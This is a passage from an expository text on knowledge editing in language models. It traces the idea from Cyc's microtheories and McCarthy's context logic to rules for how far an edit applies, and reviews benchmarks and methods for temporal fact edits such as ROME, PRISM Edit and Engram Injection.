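The largest test of these ideas was Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began writing by hand in 1984. They first put every statement into a single flat "world". Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that this became harder as Cyc grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories. R. V. Guha did most of the work of building them and wrote a dissertation on contexts, and McCarthy adopted Guha's notation.

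Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compares Cyc's contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, each small and solid, joined to others at only a few points. "You can usually see people's noses" is true in an everyday context, while "You cannot see anything" is true in total darkness. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report about 10,000 named contexts. Cyc could name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there were none in the real world. When a new statement seemed to contradict an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it, who could then put the two in separate contexts, such as the years in which each was true.

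Each microtheory had to be consistent, but the whole knowledge base did not. *Microtheories*, a short account of the design, contrasts this with trying to maintain global consistency, and gives the example of a naive and a formal theory of physics, which are useful in different situations and may include incompatible facts. *Microtheories v2* describes microtheories as sets of possible worlds that follow from what particular speakers have said, which makes them much like Lewis's fragments.

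Cyc used context-relative consistency as an engineering policy, but many of its contexts didn't need this weaker standard. The statements about darkness, Star Wars and the different years are compatible once each includes its own assumptions. The two theories of physics are an exception if they make conflicting predictions about the same falling ball.

One could try to remove even that conflict by adding more assumptions. Lenat's 1998 example is a cult that believed a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A newspaper would not assert this, but it could say that if the cult's beliefs are right, there is a UFO behind the comet. But the same method removes any contradiction. "If the model's Urdu answers are right, Berg is prime minister" doesn't conflict with anything. The added assumption has to be one that the person asking makes, and a person who asks in Urdu isn't assuming that Berg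 is still in office.

Dividing the knowledge base also caused problems. Lenat reports that lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial special cases of it. If one context contained the rule "if P, then Q" and another contained P, a question asked in a third context might not get the answer Q, because Cyc couldn't import both. People found it slow and distracting to choose a context for each new statement, and a careless choice led to wrong answers. The right context was hard to find when there were too many, but having too few nearly returned Cyc to one flat world. In *CYC*, a case study of the project, the philosopher B. Jack Copeland found Cyc's solutions to several philosophical problems disappointing, including its treatment of reasoning from inconsistent beliefs.

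### Three rules for edit scope

The logic of contexts suggests three rules that developers could follow when they decide where an edit applies:

1. **Everywhere relevant:** the new fact holds in every context to which it is relevant.
2. **Only where licensed:** it holds only in contexts to which an explicit rule carries it.
3. **Everywhere by default, with stated exceptions:** it holds in every context except those that someone has listed.

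McCarthy has a formula for the third rule:

specializes(c₁, c₂) ∧ ¬ab(p, c₁, c₂) ∧ ist(c₂, p) ⊃ ist(c₁, p)

Under this rule, if c₁ is a more specific version of c₂ and p is true in c₂, then p is also true in c₁ unless the case is abnormal (ab). Cyc imported statements into more specific contexts in much the same way, and a statement in the specific context could override an imported one.

The next table applies a simple version of each rule to Norland. In the first column of answers, the edit applies to any prompt that asks about the country's prime minister. In the second, developers have licensed it only for direct questions in English and their rewordings. In the third, it applies except to prompts about dates before June 2026, stories set before then, and people who haven't heard the news.

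| Prompt | Everywhere relevant | Only where licensed | By default, with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or reworded question | Dahl | Dahl | Dahl |
| Question in Urdu | Dahl | Berg (wrong) | Dahl |
| Prime minister's town | Dahl's | Berg's (wrong) | Dahl's |
| Prime minister in 2022 | Dahl (wrong) | Berg | Berg |
| Novel set in 2022 | Dahl (wrong) | Berg | Berg |
| Ida's belief | Dahl (wrong) | Berg | Berg |
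| Check the claim about Dahl | True | False (wrong) | True |

The first rule makes mistakes because its idea of relevance is crude. It gets every row right if the edit says that Dahl has been prime minister since June 2026 and a prompt counts as relevant only when this fact affects the correct answer. But then someone, or the model itself, has to work out which answers the fact affects.

The third rule avoids most of that work if its exceptions are precise. An exception for every question with a date would give the wrong answer for July 2026, and one for all novels would be wrong for a realistic novel set later that year. The exception for Ida also ends once she gets home and reads a newspaper. For an ordinary, well-supported update, the third rule seems best in practice, because its exceptions cover cases where the question changes, and developers can list those cases in advance.

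The second rule fails the way Cyc did when it couldn't import a statement, and it leaves the model globally inconsistent. The rule suits only edits that developers want to confine, such as a falsehood planted for a test.

None of the rules settles how an edit should affect less certain beliefs. Suppose someone asks who Norland's finance minister is. The model should become less sure of its old answer if new prime ministers there usually choose a new cabinet, but its confidence should barely change if the cabinet normally stays. Hase and colleagues note that a rational response to new information depends on such background beliefs, and that, as far as they know, no earlier work on editing had checked which ones a model held.

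### Edits that overwrite the past

Early weight edits behaved like the crude version of the first rule. Yin and colleagues built the AToKe benchmark from 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive heads of government. Each edit started from an old fact that GPT-J could recall. After one edit with ROME, the model correctly answered 99.99 per cent of dated questions about the new fact, but only 2.41 per cent of dated questions about the old one. It correctly answered 1.56 per cent of undated questions about the previous holder.

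The edits used dated prompts. For example, researchers might train the model to say that Trump was president from 2017 to 2021, then ask who was president from 2009 to 2017. Including the dates in the edit was not enough to limit its effect to those years.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, explain why. At the point where ROME and its relatives write an edit, Llama-3-8B's internal state was almost the same whether the prompt mentioned the old date or the new one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. If k_new and k_old are the keys for the two prompts and ΔW is the change to the matrix, then

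‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k_new − k_old‖

When the keys are nearly equal, the edit has nearly the same effect on both prompts. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit, though that may be too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length, so separating dates at this point may be difficult but not impossible.

They also found that later layers combine the subject with the date. Their method, PRISM Edit, therefore writes a single value for the subject and leaves it to those layers to produce the right answer for each date. It chooses the value that minimises

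L_new + 2L_old + 2L_undated + Ω

The first three terms are the model's errors on a prompt with the new date, a prompt with the old date and a prompt with no date. For the prompt with no date, the current answer is correct. Ω is a penalty that limits side effects.

They tested it on TimeConflict, a new benchmark of 22,708 changes, such as changes of employer, office or sports team. The table gives Llama-3-8B's percentage of correct answers on a sample of 1,000 real changes.

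| Method | New date | Old date | No date | Both dated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 19.4 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 37.4 |

METO is Yin and colleagues' own method, which edits the old and new facts together. PRISM Edit clearly did best, but it still failed at least one of the two dated questions in more than 60 per cent of cases. It got both right at close to the 36 per cent rate expected if success on each question were independent of the other (0.592 × 0.608).

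The benchmark's old-date scores mostly measure whether a method can write two dated facts. The unedited model knew only 15.7 per cent of the old answers, and the researchers gave MEMIT and AlphaEdit the old fact as a separate edit. In the Norland edit, by contrast, the model already knows about Berg and only has to keep that knowledge.

Huang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that bear on the rules for scope. In the first, the model gave the current answer to at most 45 per cent of undated questions when they left out the training on undated prompts, compared with at least 69 per cent when they included it. Developers therefore have to include a sensible default in the edit, because it doesn't appear by itself. In the second, they blocked the flow of information about the date in some early layers. The model then got both dated questions right 23 per cent of the time, down from 74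 per cent, while its answers to undated questions were unaffected. The edited model was evidently using the date, as an agent with a single function from times to prime ministers would.

*RAG or Learning?* (2026) reports a similar failure in WISE, which stores its edits in a gated side memory. After a series of edits about who was the world's richest person at different times, the model gave the same answer whatever the date. The paper concludes that parameter edits can't represent several states of the same fact because they don't model time. PRISM Edit's results suggest that parameter edits can do this, though not yet reliably.

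### Giving the model a clock

Another way to handle dates is to give the model the time separately from the question. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) stores dated facts in a small set of extra parameters added to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and supplies the current time as 31 numbers. If a user prefers Boston at first and Seattle later, the model should name the city the user preferred at the time supplied.

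In early tests, this seemed to work. With 100 changed facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 94.8 per cent of cases after the change, and did the reverse in 99 per cent of cases before it. But a model can give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one and still write something else. In a stricter test, the researchers had it write answers to 62 pairs of questions, one from before a change and one from after, at a time interval left out of training. It got none of the pairs right. The same Qwen model got 59 right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records.

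But a dated record in the prompt is not always enough. In an earlier comparison, the model answered both questions correctly for only 25 per cent of pairs when its prompt included the whole history. When the researchers removed every record later than the date in question, the figure rose to 89 per cent. Most errors were on questions about the time before the change. Given a full list of Norland's prime ministers, such a model might well say that Dahl governed in 2022. Removing the later records enforces the exception for earlier dates in a step outside the model, where it is easy to check.

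### Leaks, and edits that conflict with everything else

An edit about Norland should also leave the model's answer about a neighbouring country's prime minister unchanged. When Siavoshian and colleagues used their method to replace facts that the model already knew, its score for preserving other facts fell from 0.87 to 0.80. This effect on other facts is modest compared with ROME's on RippleEdits. Holding fixed the time the model receives hardly changed the score (0.81), so the effect doesn't seem to depend on that time.

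To measure leaks, researchers need control questions whose answers should stay the same. *ViAdminShift* uses administrative units that the same reform left unchanged. For Norland, good controls would be the head of state and the neighbouring country's prime minister. The finance minister would be a poor control, because it might be reasonable to infer from a new prime minister that the finance minister has changed too.

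Controls are harder to find when an edit affects many facts. Cohen and colleagues use "severity" to mean the number of facts an edit affects. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country and perhaps the language spoken in the city. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. If someone then asks who is likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship, it is unclear whether the British teams should still be in it.

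Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on false facts of this kind, choosing ones whose original versions were common in ordinary text. The model answered only 17.86 per cent of questions about related facts correctly. They attribute this to contradictions between the edits and everything else the model had learned. A change of prime minister contradicts very little, so results for edits like the one about Oceania may be a poor guide to how well a model can learn real news.

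For a fairer test, Zheng and colleagues invented events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup, and checked by hand that they were consistent with one another. These events rarely contradict anything a model has learned, but models still made too little use of them. With methods that retrieve the relevant facts and put them in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.09 per cent, mainly because it declined to answer 72.53 per cent of the time. A test for contradictions alone would have missed most of these failures. Their training method, which rewards answers that use the new facts over outdated, invented or needlessly evasive ones, scored about 14 points higher than earlier methods.
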